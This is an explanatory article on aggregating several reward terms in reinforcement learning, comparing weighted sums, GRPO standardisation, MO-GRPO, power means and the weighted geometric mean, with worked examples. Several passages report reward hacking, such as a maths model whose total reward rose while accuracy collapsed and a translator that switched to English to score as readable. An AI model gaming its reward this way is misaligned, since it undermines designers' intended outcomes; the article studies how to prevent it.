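# Combining reward terms by weighted geometric mean in reinforcement learning

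## Why adding reward terms lets a system neglect some of them

The weighted geometric mean combines several scores into one reward in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. It multiplies the scores, whereas most designers add them. The main argument for multiplying is that when scores are added, a system can earn a high total while neglecting one of the things the total was meant to measure.

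A reinforcement learning system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to get higher rewards. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose what to do. For a language model, the policy is the probabilities it gives to the possible answers to a prompt. Some tasks give a reward at every step, as when a robot arm moves towards a target. The return is then the sum of the rewards over the whole task, usually with later rewards counting for less (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, with γ between 0 and 1). The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. A language model that answers a maths question normally gets a single reward, after a program or a second model has checked the finished answer, so the return is the same as the reward.

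One score rarely covers everything a designer wants. A correct answer can run to ten pages, and a faithful translation can be too hard for its readers. Designers therefore write several scores, called reward terms, such as one for correctness and another for brevity. Safety is another reason to use several terms. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) suggested that a combination of rewards might be harder to game than a single one, and mentioned averaging them or taking the minimum. It also warned that some bad behaviour could affect all the rewards together.

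In reward hacking, a system raises its measured reward while the outcome that the designer wanted gets worse. For example, an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes instead of cleaning. In that case the measurement is at fault. With several reward terms, the fault can instead lie in how the designer combined them, even if every term is sound. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, describe a run on maths problems in which the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

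If one answer is more correct and another is shorter, their separate scores for correctness and length do not determine which answer is better. The learning algorithm needs one signed number per answer, which sets whether that answer becomes more or less probable and by how much. An aggregation rule is the function that computes this number from the scores.

The usual aggregation rule is the weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation. With K reward terms r₁ to r_K, and weights w₁ to w_K that are not negative and add up to one, the reward is

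R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K.

Adding reward terms is attractive partly because it is convenient. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) points out that a problem with a weighted sum of objectives is always equivalent to an ordinary problem with a single reward function, so every standard algorithm works on it unchanged. This equivalence also means that the optimiser receives only the combined reward, with nothing to indicate that it came from several objectives.

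### A short guess against a decent answer

Suppose a grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 on correctness, with partial credit, and from 0 to 1 on brevity, and the designer weights the two equally. Answer A is mostly right and of middling length, and scores 0.7 on correctness and 0.5 on brevity. Answer B is a short guess, and scores 0.25 on correctness and 1.0 on brevity. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.60 for A and 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.625 for B. The guess gets the higher reward because its gain of 0.5 in brevity outweighs its loss of 0.45 in correctness. When a gain on one term makes up for a loss on another in this way, it is called compensation.

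Raising the weight on correctness can stop one answer that neglects a term from winning, but others can still win. If correctness has weight w and brevity has weight 1 − w, A scores 0.5 + 0.2w and B scores 1 − 0.75w, so A beats B once w exceeds about 0.53. At w = 0.6, however, A scores 0.62, while an answer with 0.4 for correctness and 1.0 for brevity scores 0.64. At w = 0.8, A beats that answer but can lose to one that neglects brevity instead: A scores 0.66, while an answer with 0.85 for correctness and 0 for brevity scores 0.68.

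The weight w sets a fixed exchange rate between correctness and brevity. One point of correctness is worth w/(1 − w) points of brevity, which is 1 at equal weights, 1.5 at w = 0.6 and 4 at w = 0.8. Raising brevity by 0.1 adds (1 − w)/10 to the reward whether the answer is perfect or nonsensical. No choice of weights changes this, because each term adds to the reward independently of the others.

How much this matters in training depends on which term is easier to raise, and brevity is usually much easier than correctness. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on competition maths with one term for a correct final answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). They held the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length, which designers would expect to increase the share of answers over the limit. Under GRPO,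 the algorithm described below, cutting the length weight to 0.75 and then to 0.5 changed that share by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points on the AIME, a hard school mathematics competition. The share changed clearly only when the weight reached 0.25. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found that correctness collapsed completely in models trained on a sum of the terms, and that lowering the weight on the secondary term delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

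### How GRPO turns totals into updates

Many of the language-model experiments on this question use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the others. Older methods instead train a second network to predict how much reward a prompt should bring, and use that prediction to distinguish good results from ordinary ones.

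The procedure has four steps. The model writes a group of G answers to one prompt. The designer's aggregation rule gives each answer a total reward. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. This third step is group standardisation, and its result is the answer's advantage:

advantage of answer i = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

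Finally, the algorithm changes the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Full versions also limit the size of each update and penalise drift from a reference model.

A group of four answers might contain A and B, along with C, which is long and nearly all correct, and D, which is mostly wrong and not especially short.

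| Answer | Correctness | Brevity | Equal-weight total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.600 | +0.76 |
| B | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.625 | +1.02 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.500 | −0.25 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.375 | −1.52 |

The mean total is 0.525, and the deviations from it are 0.075, 0.100, −0.025 and −0.150. Their squares average 0.0097, so the standard deviation is 0.098. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives the last column. The update favours B, the guess, most strongly and makes C, the most correct of the four answers, less likely. The next group will probably contain more answers like B.

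The advantages depend only on the totals' relative positions, so adding 10 to every total or doubling every total doesn't change them. Liu and colleagues give an example with two answers and two terms that are each either 0 or 1. Totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (with the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1), and so do totals of 0 and 2. Training therefore reinforces a joint success, an answer that satisfies both terms, no more strongly than an answer that satisfies one. When a prompt's answers score almost alike, their standard deviation is small, so dividing by it also turns small differences between them into large advantages, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out for this reason.

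The problem is worse on hard prompts, where all the answers may be wrong. Correctness is then zero for the whole group, so the differences between totals, and therefore the advantages, depend only on brevity. The model learns to be brief on the prompts where it most needed to work longer.

### Standardising each term separately

In the group of four, correctness and brevity happen to vary by about the same amount, with standard deviations of 0.31 and 0.32. Often the terms in a sum vary by very different amounts, and the model then learns mostly from those that vary most. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives how strongly the GRPO advantage correlates with each reward term in a large group. If the terms are uncorrelated, the correlation for term i is σᵢ/σ, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that term and σ is that of the total. (In general it is (σᵢ² + X)/(σσᵢ), where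 X is the sum of the term's covariances with all the others.) One of the paper's simulations has two terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total then has a standard deviation of √26, about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The model learns almost entirely from the second term, even if the designer cares more about the first. Dropping GRPO's division of the advantage by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, leaves these correlations unchanged.

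Multiplying a term by w also multiplies its standard deviation by w, so a term's influence on the policy depends on its weight times its original standard deviation. Equal weights therefore give equal influence only if the original standard deviations are equal. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports a case from training without an answer key, where one term measured agreement among sampled answers and the other measured the model's certainty. When the two terms were added together before standardisation, the certainty term dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten.

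Ichihara and colleagues propose MO-GRPO (multi-objective GRPO), which standardises each term within the group before adding the terms together, instead of standardising their sum. If the K terms are uncorrelated, each then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 for two terms. In the paper's example, three outputs score 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on one term and 0.15, 0.13 and 0.05 on the other. Standardising the sums gives advantages of about −1.26, 0.07 and 1.19, so the third output gets the highest advantage because of its score on the first term. (The paper prints other figures for this step, which do not follow from its inputs.) Standardising the terms separately gives −0.30, 0.46 and −0.16, so the middle output gets the highest advantage. A spread of 0.1 on the second term now has as much effect as a spread of 0.8 on the first, which is sensible if the units are arbitrary but a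 mistake if the difference in scale is meaningful.

They tested MO-GRPO in four settings. The first was a bandit problem, in which the learner repeatedly picks one of 50 options and sees noisy rewards. The three reward terms had noise with standard deviations of 10, about 1 and 0.1. MO-GRPO found good options faster than GRPO, which was slow to learn from the less noisy terms or failed to. This shows that standardising each term separately helps the learner use a clear signal alongside a noisy one. But the experiment didn't test conflicts between terms, because each option had nearly the same average reward on all three, so an option that was best on one was best on all.

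The second setting was a simulated two-joint arm with a separate reward term for closeness to each of four targets. MO-GRPO's total reward per step was 1.48, compared with 1.29 for GRPO and about 1.76 for the best possible policy. With five random seeds and a spread of about 0.25 on each method's figure, the difference between the two methods is suggestive at most. When the researchers set the standard deviation of the first term to 2, the totals were 1.40 for MO-GRPO and 1.14 for GRPO. MO-GRPO did about as well as GRPO on that term and better on the other three.

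In the translation experiment, models had to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward term measured accuracy with BLEURT, a learned measure of closeness to a reference translation, and the other measured readability. The readability score varied more than the accuracy score. A small Llama model trained with GRPO learned to answer in simple English, because text without Japanese characters scored as highly readable. Its readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, rated its output better than the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. With MO-GRPO, readability was 0.69 and accuracy was 0.66, and the judge rated the trained model's output better 68.8% of the time.

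Much of this was due to the bad readability score, as results for the same model on Chinese show. GRPO produced non-Chinese output in 68.7% of cases and had a win rate of 33.2%, while MO-GRPO did so in 5.6% of cases and had a win rate of 71.7%. The researchers then added a large penalty to the readability score for output in the wrong language. GRPO's win rate rose to 71.5% and MO-GRPO's to 74.0%, so correcting the score removed most of the advantage of standardising the terms separately.

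In the last setting, general instruction following, one term was a reward model that tends to score long answers higher, and the other rewarded staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised the first at the expense of the second. MO-GRPO barely changed either, taking a Qwen model from 5.55 to 5.51 on the reward model and from 0.42 to 0.44 on length. Ichihara and colleagues regard staying near the starting point as the right behaviour when two important terms conflict. A less generous reading is that the model learned little. If two standardised terms are exact opposites, they add up to zero for every answer and provide no learning signal.

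MO-GRPO corrects the scale of the terms but still adds them. In the group of four, standardising correctness and brevity separately and then adding gives 0.49 for A, 0.60 for B, −0.12 for C and −0.97 for D, so B is still first and C is still below zero. The method also doesn't help when every answer is wrong. A term that is constant within the group standardises to zero, as *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) notes of the closely related GDPO, so again only brevity remains. GDPO also standardises each term before adding. In the length experiments of Liu and colleagues, GDPO and GRPO both reached a full score on length within about 100 steps while correctness dropped, though GDPO recovered better afterwards. Li and colleagues found that MO-GRPO could also collapse onto the easy term.

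Multiplying the terms instead of adding them makes the gain from each term depend on the others. A correct answer gains a lot from being brief, a mostly wrong one gains little, and one whose correctness is zero gains nothing. The weighted geometric mean is a product in which each term is first raised to a power equal to its weight, so a designer can still make one term matter more than another.

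## The weighted geometric mean and what a low term does to it

With K reward terms r₁ to r_K, none of them negative, and positive weights w₁ to w_K that add up to one, the weighted geometric mean is

G = r₁^(w₁) × r₂^(w₂) × … × r_K^(w_K).

For two terms with equal weights, G is the square root of their product. G always lies between the lowest score and the highest, so if every term scores 0.6, G is 0.6. The terms can't be negative because a fractional power of a negative number is generally not a real number.

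If all the terms are above zero, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log G = w₁ log r₁ + w₂ log r₂ + … + w_K log r_K.

The geometric mean therefore ranks answers exactly as a weighted sum of the scores' logarithms would. Taking logarithms changes how much a loss counts. The natural logarithm falls by 0.69 both when a score drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and when it drops from 0.02 to 0.01, although the first drop is forty times as large in points.

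The weighted geometric mean with equal weights ranks answer A above answer B, reversing the order given by the weighted sum. A scores 0.7 on correctness and 0.5 on brevity, so its G = √0.35 ≈ 0.592. B, the short guess, scores 0.25 on correctness and 1.0 on brevity, so its G = √0.25 = 0.50.

A somewhat better guess still beats A, however. Answer E scores 0.4 on correctness and 1.0 on brevity, so its G is √0.4 = 0.632, compared with 0.592 for A. Under the geometric mean, a guess with full marks for brevity beats A if its correctness is above 0.35, whereas under the sum it needs only 0.20. The geometric mean therefore limits how much brevity can compensate for low correctness, but some compensation remains. The ranking also depends on the weights. A overtakes E once the weight on correctness exceeds about 0.55, compared with 0.625 under the sum.

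In the group of four from the GRPO example, G is 0.592 for A, 0.500 for B, and 0.300 for both C (long and nearly all correct) and D (mostly wrong). Group standardisation turns these into advantages of +1.33, +0.61, −0.97 and −0.97. The update now favours A most strongly, but it still makes the guess B more likely. C, the most correct answer, gets the same advantage as D because its brevity score is only 0.1. At equal weights, the formula penalises a low brevity score as severely as a low correctness score, so a designer who cares mainly about correctness may prefer a one-sided gate.

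### The exchange rate between terms

Suppose correctness falls by 1%. To keep G the same, brevity must rise by about w₁/w₂ per cent, where w₁ is the weight on correctness and w₂ the weight on brevity. This follows from the logarithmic form. A small relative change in a term changes its logarithm by the same fraction, so G stays constant when

w₁ × (relative change in r₁) + w₂ × (relative change in r₂) = 0.

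If r₁ falls by 1%, r₂ must rise by about 1% to keep the weighted geometric mean unchanged when the weights are equal, and by about 3% when w₁ is 0.75 and w₂ is 0.25. The exact rule, which matters for larger changes, is that if r₁ shrinks by a factor of f, r₂ must grow by a factor of f^(w₁/w₂). With equal weights, for example, r₂ must double if r₁ halves.

In points, the exchange rate between correctness and brevity depends on the answer's current scores. One point of correctness is worth (w₁/w₂) × (r₂/r₁) points of brevity. With equal weights, that is 0.71 for A, 4 for B and 0.11 for the long answer C, whereas the weighted sum fixes the rate at 1 for all three. Under the geometric mean, a point is always worth more on the term that is lower relative to its weight.

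Under the geometric mean, the gain from improving an easy term also depends on the answer's other scores. Raising brevity from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.067 to G for a perfectly correct answer, but only 0.0067 for one that scores 0.01 on correctness. G rises by 9.5% in both cases, so there is still some incentive to shorten a nearly worthless answer.

How much a high score can make up for a low one depends on whether the scores have a maximum. Brevity can't exceed 1, so no answer with a correctness below 0.35 can match A at equal weights. In general, if all terms have a maximum of 1, a reward of G guarantees that term k scores at least G^(1/w_k), since term k is lowest when every other term is 1. There is no such guarantee without a maximum. For example, if the second score could reach 35, it would make up for a correctness of 0.01. Learned reward models often have no natural maximum, so the scale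 of the terms matters a good deal.

### The veto and ordinary sensitivity

If any term is zero, G is zero, whatever the other terms are. This veto holds for every positive weight, however small. When a term is low but not zero, how much G falls depends strongly on that term's weight. The table gives G when one term has the score in the left column and all the others are perfect.

| Score of the low term | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.01 |
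|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.933 | 0.993 |
| 0.1 | 0.316 | 0.794 | 0.977 |
| 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.631 | 0.955 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.398 | 0.912 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A term with a weight of 0.01 reduces the reward by about 4.5% when its score is 0.01, and to zero when its score is 0. The score would have to fall to about 8 × 10⁻³¹ to halve the reward. A designer who gives a minor term a tiny weight therefore makes it unimportant except at a score of 0, where it overrides every other term. Whether a grader returns 0 or 0.01 for a bad answer often depends on an arbitrary choice by whoever wrote it. Setting a floor above zero for the score stops a single term from eliminating the reward, but the designer then has to choose the floor.

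The geometric mean also becomes less sensitive to a single low term as more terms are added. With ten equally weighted terms, each has a weight of 0.1, so an answer that scores 0.01 on one and 1 on the other nine gets a reward of 0.63. This is stricter than the weighted sum, which would give 0.90, but it is still a high reward for an answer that almost completely fails one requirement.

### Desirability functions in quality engineering

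The rule first became popular in industrial engineering, where the veto was the reason for using it. Engineers often have to choose settings for a process whose product must meet several specifications at once. In 1965, Harrington proposed translating each measured property into a desirability between 0 and 1 and combining the desirabilities with a geometric mean. *The desirability Package* (Kuhn, 2016) describes software that follows this approach but replaces Harrington's exponential curves with the simpler functions that Derringer and Suich published in 1980.

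According to *Multiple responses*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, the method is based on the idea that a product is completely unacceptable if one of its properties is outside its limits. That property gets a desirability of zero, which makes the product's overall desirability zero.

Derringer and Suich's function for a property that should be large is 0 below a lower limit L and 1 above a target T. Between them it is

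d = ((Y − L) / (T − L))^s,

where Y is the measured value and s is an exponent that the engineer chooses. Halfway between limit and target, d is 0.5 if s = 1, 0.25 if s = 2 and 0.71 if s = 0.5. A property with an ideal middle value gets one such slope on each side. Inside a geometric mean, s acts much as a weight does, since raising d to the power s and then to the power w is the same as raising it to the power sw.

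Derringer and Suich's example was a rubber compound for tyre treads. Engineers could vary the amounts of silica, a silane coupling agent and sulphur, and they wanted good values for abrasion resistance, stiffness, elongation at break and hardness. Hardness had to be between 60 and 75, with a target of 67.5, so the predicted hardness of 69.26 at the best settings gives a desirability of 0.76. The other desirabilities were 0.34 for abrasion resistance, 1.0 for stiffness and 0.49 for elongation. The geometric mean of the four is 0.596, compared with an arithmetic mean of 0.65. Abrasion resistance was weak even at the best settings, but all four properties were within their limits, as the method was designed to ensure. NIST warns that the model for stiffness fitted the data poorly and that engineers should confirm the predicted optimum with further runs.

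According to its documentation, the statistics program JMP adds weights to the scheme, called importance values, and rescales them to sum to one. It avoids Derringer and Suich's functions because their corners can cause problems for its optimiser. Steuer (1999), in *Multi-Criteria-Optimisation and Desirability Indices*, argues that gradient-based techniques are not in general appropriate for these indices. That objection applies only partly to reinforcement learning. GRPO never differentiates the reward with respect to the answer, but it has nothing to learn from when every answer in a group gets a reward of zero.

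For engineers, a desirability of zero meant that a product had failed its specification, so it was correct for one zero to make the combined score zero. Reward designers often have no such threshold, because the zero point of a reward model or a readability formula may not correspond to any failure.

### Power means

The geometric mean belongs to a family of rules that run from very forgiving to very strict. The weighted power mean with exponent p is

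M_p = (w₁r₁^p + w₂r₂^p + … + w_K r_K^p)^(1/p).

At p = 1, M_p is the weighted sum, or arithmetic mean. At p = −1, it is the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but M_p approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. M_p approaches the lowest score as p goes to minus infinity and the highest as p goes to plus infinity. For any fixed set of scores, M_p never falls as p rises.

The next table compares A, B and E under four power means and three related rules, with equal weights where a rule uses weights.

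| Rule | A (0.7, 0.5) | B (0.25, 1.0) | E (0.4, 1.0) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.700 | E, B, A |
| Sum of log(1 + r) | 0.936 | 0.916 | 1.030 | E, A, B |
| Geometric mean | 0.592 | 0.500 | 0.632 | E, A, B |
| Plain product | 0.350 | 0.250 | 0.400 | E, A, B |
| Harmonic mean | 0.583 | 0.400 | 0.571 | A, E, B |
| Smooth minimum | 0.554 | 0.267 | 0.428 | A, E, B |
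| Minimum | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.400 | A, E, B |

A designer who thinks A should beat E needs a stricter rule than the equal-weight geometric mean, or a higher weight on correctness. Among the power means, A scores higher than E once p falls below about −0.75. Correctness counts for more at B as the rule gets stricter: one point of it is worth 1 point of brevity under the sum, 4 under the geometric mean and 16 under the harmonic mean.

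The power mean M_p is zero whenever any term is zero if p is at or below zero, but not if p is above zero. At p = 0.5, for example, equally weighted scores of 0 and 1 give 0.25. Since M_p rises with p and the geometric mean is the p = 0 case, it is the most lenient power mean that gives zero reward when any term is zero.

In *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025) prove a lower bound on the weakest term for the equal-weight family. If n terms lie between 0 and 1 and their power mean is y, the lowest term is at least (n(y^p − 1) + 1)^(1/p). With two terms and y = 0.5, the guaranteed minimum is 0 for the sum, 0.25 for the geometric mean, 0.33 for the harmonic mean and 0.38 for p = −2. At y = 0.9, these minimums rise to 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83. (The paper's worked example gives a minimum of 0.38 for a mean of 0.9, but under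 its own formula 0.38 corresponds to a mean of 0.5.) The choice of rule therefore matters little when there are only two terms and both can be high. It matters when the terms compete or when there are many of them. With ten terms and y = 0.9, the guaranteed minimum is 0 for the sum, 0.35 for the geometric mean and 0.47 for the harmonic mean.

The plain product multiplies the scores without weights. When G weights its K terms equally, the product equals G^K, so it ranks single answers exactly as G does. It is on a different scale, since ten terms at 0.9 have a geometric mean of 0.9 but a product of 0.35. El Mabsout and colleagues object to the product because combining a score x with itself gives x² rather than x, so counting the same requirement twice makes it seem less fulfilled.

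G, its logarithm and the plain product all agree on which of two answers is better, but the choice between them matters more in training, which maximises an average over many answers. In *An exact solution in Markov decision process with multiplicative rewards*, Yao and Sun (2020) point out, for rewards multiplied over time, that an expected logarithm is not the logarithm of an expectation. The same holds here. Suppose a policy produces answers with G = 0.8 half the time and G = 0.2 the other half. If the reward is G, this policy is as good as one that always achieves 0.50. If the reward is log G, it is only as good as a steady 0.40, and if the reward is the product of two terms, it is as good as a steady 0.58. Compared with G, the logarithm therefore favours policies with consistent scores, while the product favours those with variable scores.

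### Fulfillment Priority Logic

El Mabsout and colleagues built a small language based on power means for training simulated robots. Each objective has a "fulfillment" between 0 and 1. AND combines two fulfillments with a power mean whose exponent p is zero or negative, NOT replaces a fulfillment x with 1 − x, and OR is defined from AND and NOT as in ordinary logic. With p = 0, "correct AND brief" gives A 0.59 and B 0.50, as before. "Correct OR brief" gives A 0.61 and B 1.0, since B is perfectly brief. Another operator raises the baseline of a less urgent objective so that the system works on the urgent ones first.

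The paper argues that a weighted sum behaves more like OR than AND when objectives compete. Its toy model has two settings, b₁ and b₂, each between 0 and 1, and two scores, f₁ = b₁(1 − αb₂) and f₂ = b₂(1 − αb₁), where α is the strength of the competition. At full strength (α = 1), the average of the scores is highest when one setting is 1 and the other is 0, which gives scores of 1 and 0 and an average of 0.5. The geometric mean is highest when both settings are 0.5, which gives two scores of 0.25. Here the balanced solution halves the total score, which is worthwhile only if the designer needs both objectives.

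Fulfillment Priority Logic applies its means to expected long-run scores rather than to the reward at each step. A robot that alternates between scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a geometric mean of zero at every step, but its long-run average on each term is about 0.5, and so is the geometric mean of those averages. Using long-run scores suits objectives that a robot can pursue in turn, such as moving fast and saving energy. It would be wrong for a language model whose every answer must be both correct and safe, because the model could offset unsafe correct answers with safe wrong ones.

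One experiment used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. At each step, the standard reward is the robot's forward speed, plus 1 if it is still upright, minus a small penalty for effort. Agents trained on this reward often earned about 1,000 by standing still. An alternative reward used an AND to combine the forward speeds of all the limbs with low effort at each joint, and it gave standing still a score of 0.000038. After 48,000 training steps, agents trained with the AND averaged 2,289 on the standard reward across ten random seeds, compared with 750 for agents trained without it.

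This is a large difference, but the new specification changed more than the aggregation rule. It also replaced the speed of the body with the speeds of the separate limbs and dropped the reward for staying upright, which the idle agents had been collecting. A weighted sum of the new terms would have been a fairer comparison. The paper also reports that its method learned quickly but reached a lower final performance.

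In another environment, where the main task was to balance a pendulum, the researchers squared the angle score before combining it with the score for low effort. With p = 0, this ranks outcomes in the same order as a weighted geometric mean with weights of 2/3 for angle and 1/3 for low effort. The researchers used only p = 0 and p = −1, and found that the choice affected learning speed more than the resulting behaviour.

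### Smooth minimum and soft maximin

Taking the minimum of the terms rules out compensation altogether, but it ignores every term except the worst. A smooth minimum gives the other terms some influence. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, use one to train a controller for the plasma in a simulated tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device. Their reward terms measure how close the current, density and shape of the plasma are to their targets, and how far the magnet coils are from their limits. The reward is

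R = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + a_K r_K, where a_k = exp(−5r_k) / (sum of exp(−5r_j) over all j).

This is a weighted sum whose weights depend on the scores, with low scores getting the largest weights. For B, correctness gets 98% of the weight. The researchers chose the rule because a plain sum lets the policy trade one objective for another. They say the smooth minimum rewards the policy only for improving whichever term is currently worst.

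With the smooth minimum, raising a term that is already more than 0.2 above R lowers the reward, because the term loses weight faster than it gains value. If B becomes a little longer and its brevity falls from 1.0 to 0.9, its reward rises from 0.267 to 0.274. A policy can therefore slightly increase its reward by making a good term worse, which is not possible with any power mean. The smooth minimum also has no strict veto, since scores of 0 and 1 give 0.007 rather than 0.

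Adishchev and colleagues add a bonus outside the smooth minimum. The plasma starts out touching the wall of the device, and the controller must detach it into a diverted shape. Each step after that earns an extra 1, which equals the maximum value of the smooth minimum. The researchers wanted this bonus to outweigh short deviations from the other targets, and around the transition the trained controller stretched the plasma much faster than its targets specified. A strict aggregation rule limits compensation only among the terms inside it, so a reward added outside the rule can make up for low values in all of them.

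Another compromise is to transform each score before adding them. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, wanted to give priority to the worst-off objective without ignoring the others. They argue that with dozens of objectives a strict minimum would often favour doing nothing, since almost any action makes something slightly worse. Their main rule replaces a positive value x with log(1 + x) and any other value with 1 − exp(−x), then adds the results. A gain of 2 becomes 1.10 and a loss of 2 becomes −6.39, so it takes a large gain to offset even a modest loss. The geometric mean can't treat losses this way because it doesn't accept negative values.

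For positive scores, adding log(1 + r) over the terms ranks answers in the same order as multiplying the values of 1 + r, so the rule ranks them as an equal-weight geometric mean would after adding 1 to every score. With this offset, a zero score no longer makes the whole product zero, and low scores are penalized less, which is why A leads B by only 0.936 to 0.916 in the table. In a milder variant, Smith and colleagues add the untransformed value back in, and B narrowly beats A again, by 2.103 to 2.097.

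They tested their rules in four small grid worlds with one term for performance and one for avoiding side effects. In one world, an agent can take 10 moves to walk around a corridor, 6 to cut through two doors and leave them open, or 8 to cut through and close them, as the designers wanted. The logarithmic rule learned faster than an existing method that first secures a threshold on the side-effect term and then maximises performance. This comparison doesn't show how the rule would do against a well-tuned weighted sum.

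### Geometric means over tokens and over time

Several reinforcement learning methods have "geometric mean" in their names but don't combine reward terms. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes how GRPO averages over the tokens of a single answer. For each token, GRPO divides its probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. It then multiplies each ratio by the answer's advantage and takes the arithmetic mean. The paper's method uses the geometric mean instead, which keeps one unusual token from dominating the update. If three tokens have a ratio of 1 and a fourth has a ratio of 16, the arithmetic mean is 4.75 and the geometric mean is 2.

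With a 7-billion-parameter model, this change raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 59.3% to 63.4%. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no separate terms to combine, so the result is evidence about the stability of updates, not about compensation. *One Ring to Rule Them All* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to power means over tokens, with an exponent between 0.01 and 0.99 that the algorithm sets separately for each answer. A designer could use either method with any rule for combining reward terms, including a weighted sum.

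Other work takes the geometric mean over time. Suppose each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance. The average factor is 1.05, but one win and one loss together leave the player with 0.9 of the original stake. The geometric mean of the two factors, about 0.95, describes what happens to a single player over many rounds. Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, use a modified geometric mean of this kind so that a policy accounts for long-run growth as well as the expected total. Yao and Sun multiply the rewards of successive steps and find that, in a simple linear system, the best policy then depends on the amount of random noise, whereas with added rewards it doesn't. In both cases the factors are values of a single reward at different moments, so a low factor means a bad moment. If that single reward is a weighted sum of objectives, a policy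 can still neglect one of them throughout.

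## Units, zero points and floors

A grader might score the correctness of the same answers from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 10. The weighted geometric mean ranks the answers the same way on either scale, but shifting the zero point by adding a constant to every score can change the ranking.

Suppose a designer multiplies the first term by a positive constant c for every answer. The reward becomes

(c r₁)^(w₁) × r₂^(w₂) × … × r_K^(w_K) = c^(w₁) × G.

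Multiplying the first reward term by a positive constant c multiplies the weighted geometric mean G by c^(w₁) for every answer, so the ranking of answers doesn't change. The same is true if each term is multiplied by its own constant. GRPO's update also stays the same, because group standardisation cancels the factor. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the factor changes the size of its update but not the direction.

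In a weighted sum, multiplying the first term by c has the same effect as multiplying its weight by c. With equal weights and both scores out of 1, answer A (0.7 for correctness, 0.5 for brevity) gets 0.60 and the short guess B (0.25 and 1.0) gets 0.625. If the grader marks correctness out of 10 instead, A gets 3.75 and B gets 1.75, so the order reverses. The geometric means change to 1.87 and 1.58, but A's is still 1.18 times B's.

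### Moving the zero

Adding the same constant s to every score raises every weighted sum by s, so the ranking by weighted sum stays the same, but the ranking by geometric mean can change. With equal weights, A beats B if (0.7 + s)(0.5 + s) is greater than (0.25 + s)(1 + s). The difference between the products is 0.10 − 0.05s, so A wins when s is below 2, the two tie at s = 2, and B wins when s is above 2.

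The next table gives the geometric mean of the shifted scores, with s subtracted to make the rows comparable. The last column shows how many points of brevity one point of correctness is worth at B.

| Constant s | A | B | Exchange rate at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.592 | 0.500 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.597 | 0.581 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.598 | 0.598 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.618 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 0.600 | 0.624 | 1.01 |

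As s grows, the values approach the arithmetic means of 0.600 and 0.625. This happens because log(r + s) is almost linear in r when s is much larger than r, so adding the logarithms is almost the same as adding the scores. Any positive s also removes the veto.

Subtracting a constant from every score makes the rule stricter. If the designer treats a score of 0.25 as worthless and subtracts 0.25 throughout, B's reward falls to zero. Answer E, the better guess with 0.4 for correctness and 1.0 for brevity, beat A under the original equal-weight geometric mean. After the subtraction they tie at 0.335, and A wins if the designer subtracts any more. A designer can therefore get the preferred order by changing the zero point instead of the weights.

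Temperature is the usual example of a scale with an arbitrary zero. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* includes the argument that a geometric mean of Fahrenheit temperatures is meaningless for this reason. For example, one pair of days might have temperatures of 5°C and 35°C, and a second pair might be 15°C on both days. The geometric means are 13.2 and 15 in Celsius but 62.4 and 59 in Fahrenheit, so changing the scale reverses the ranking.

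### Nash's bargaining solution

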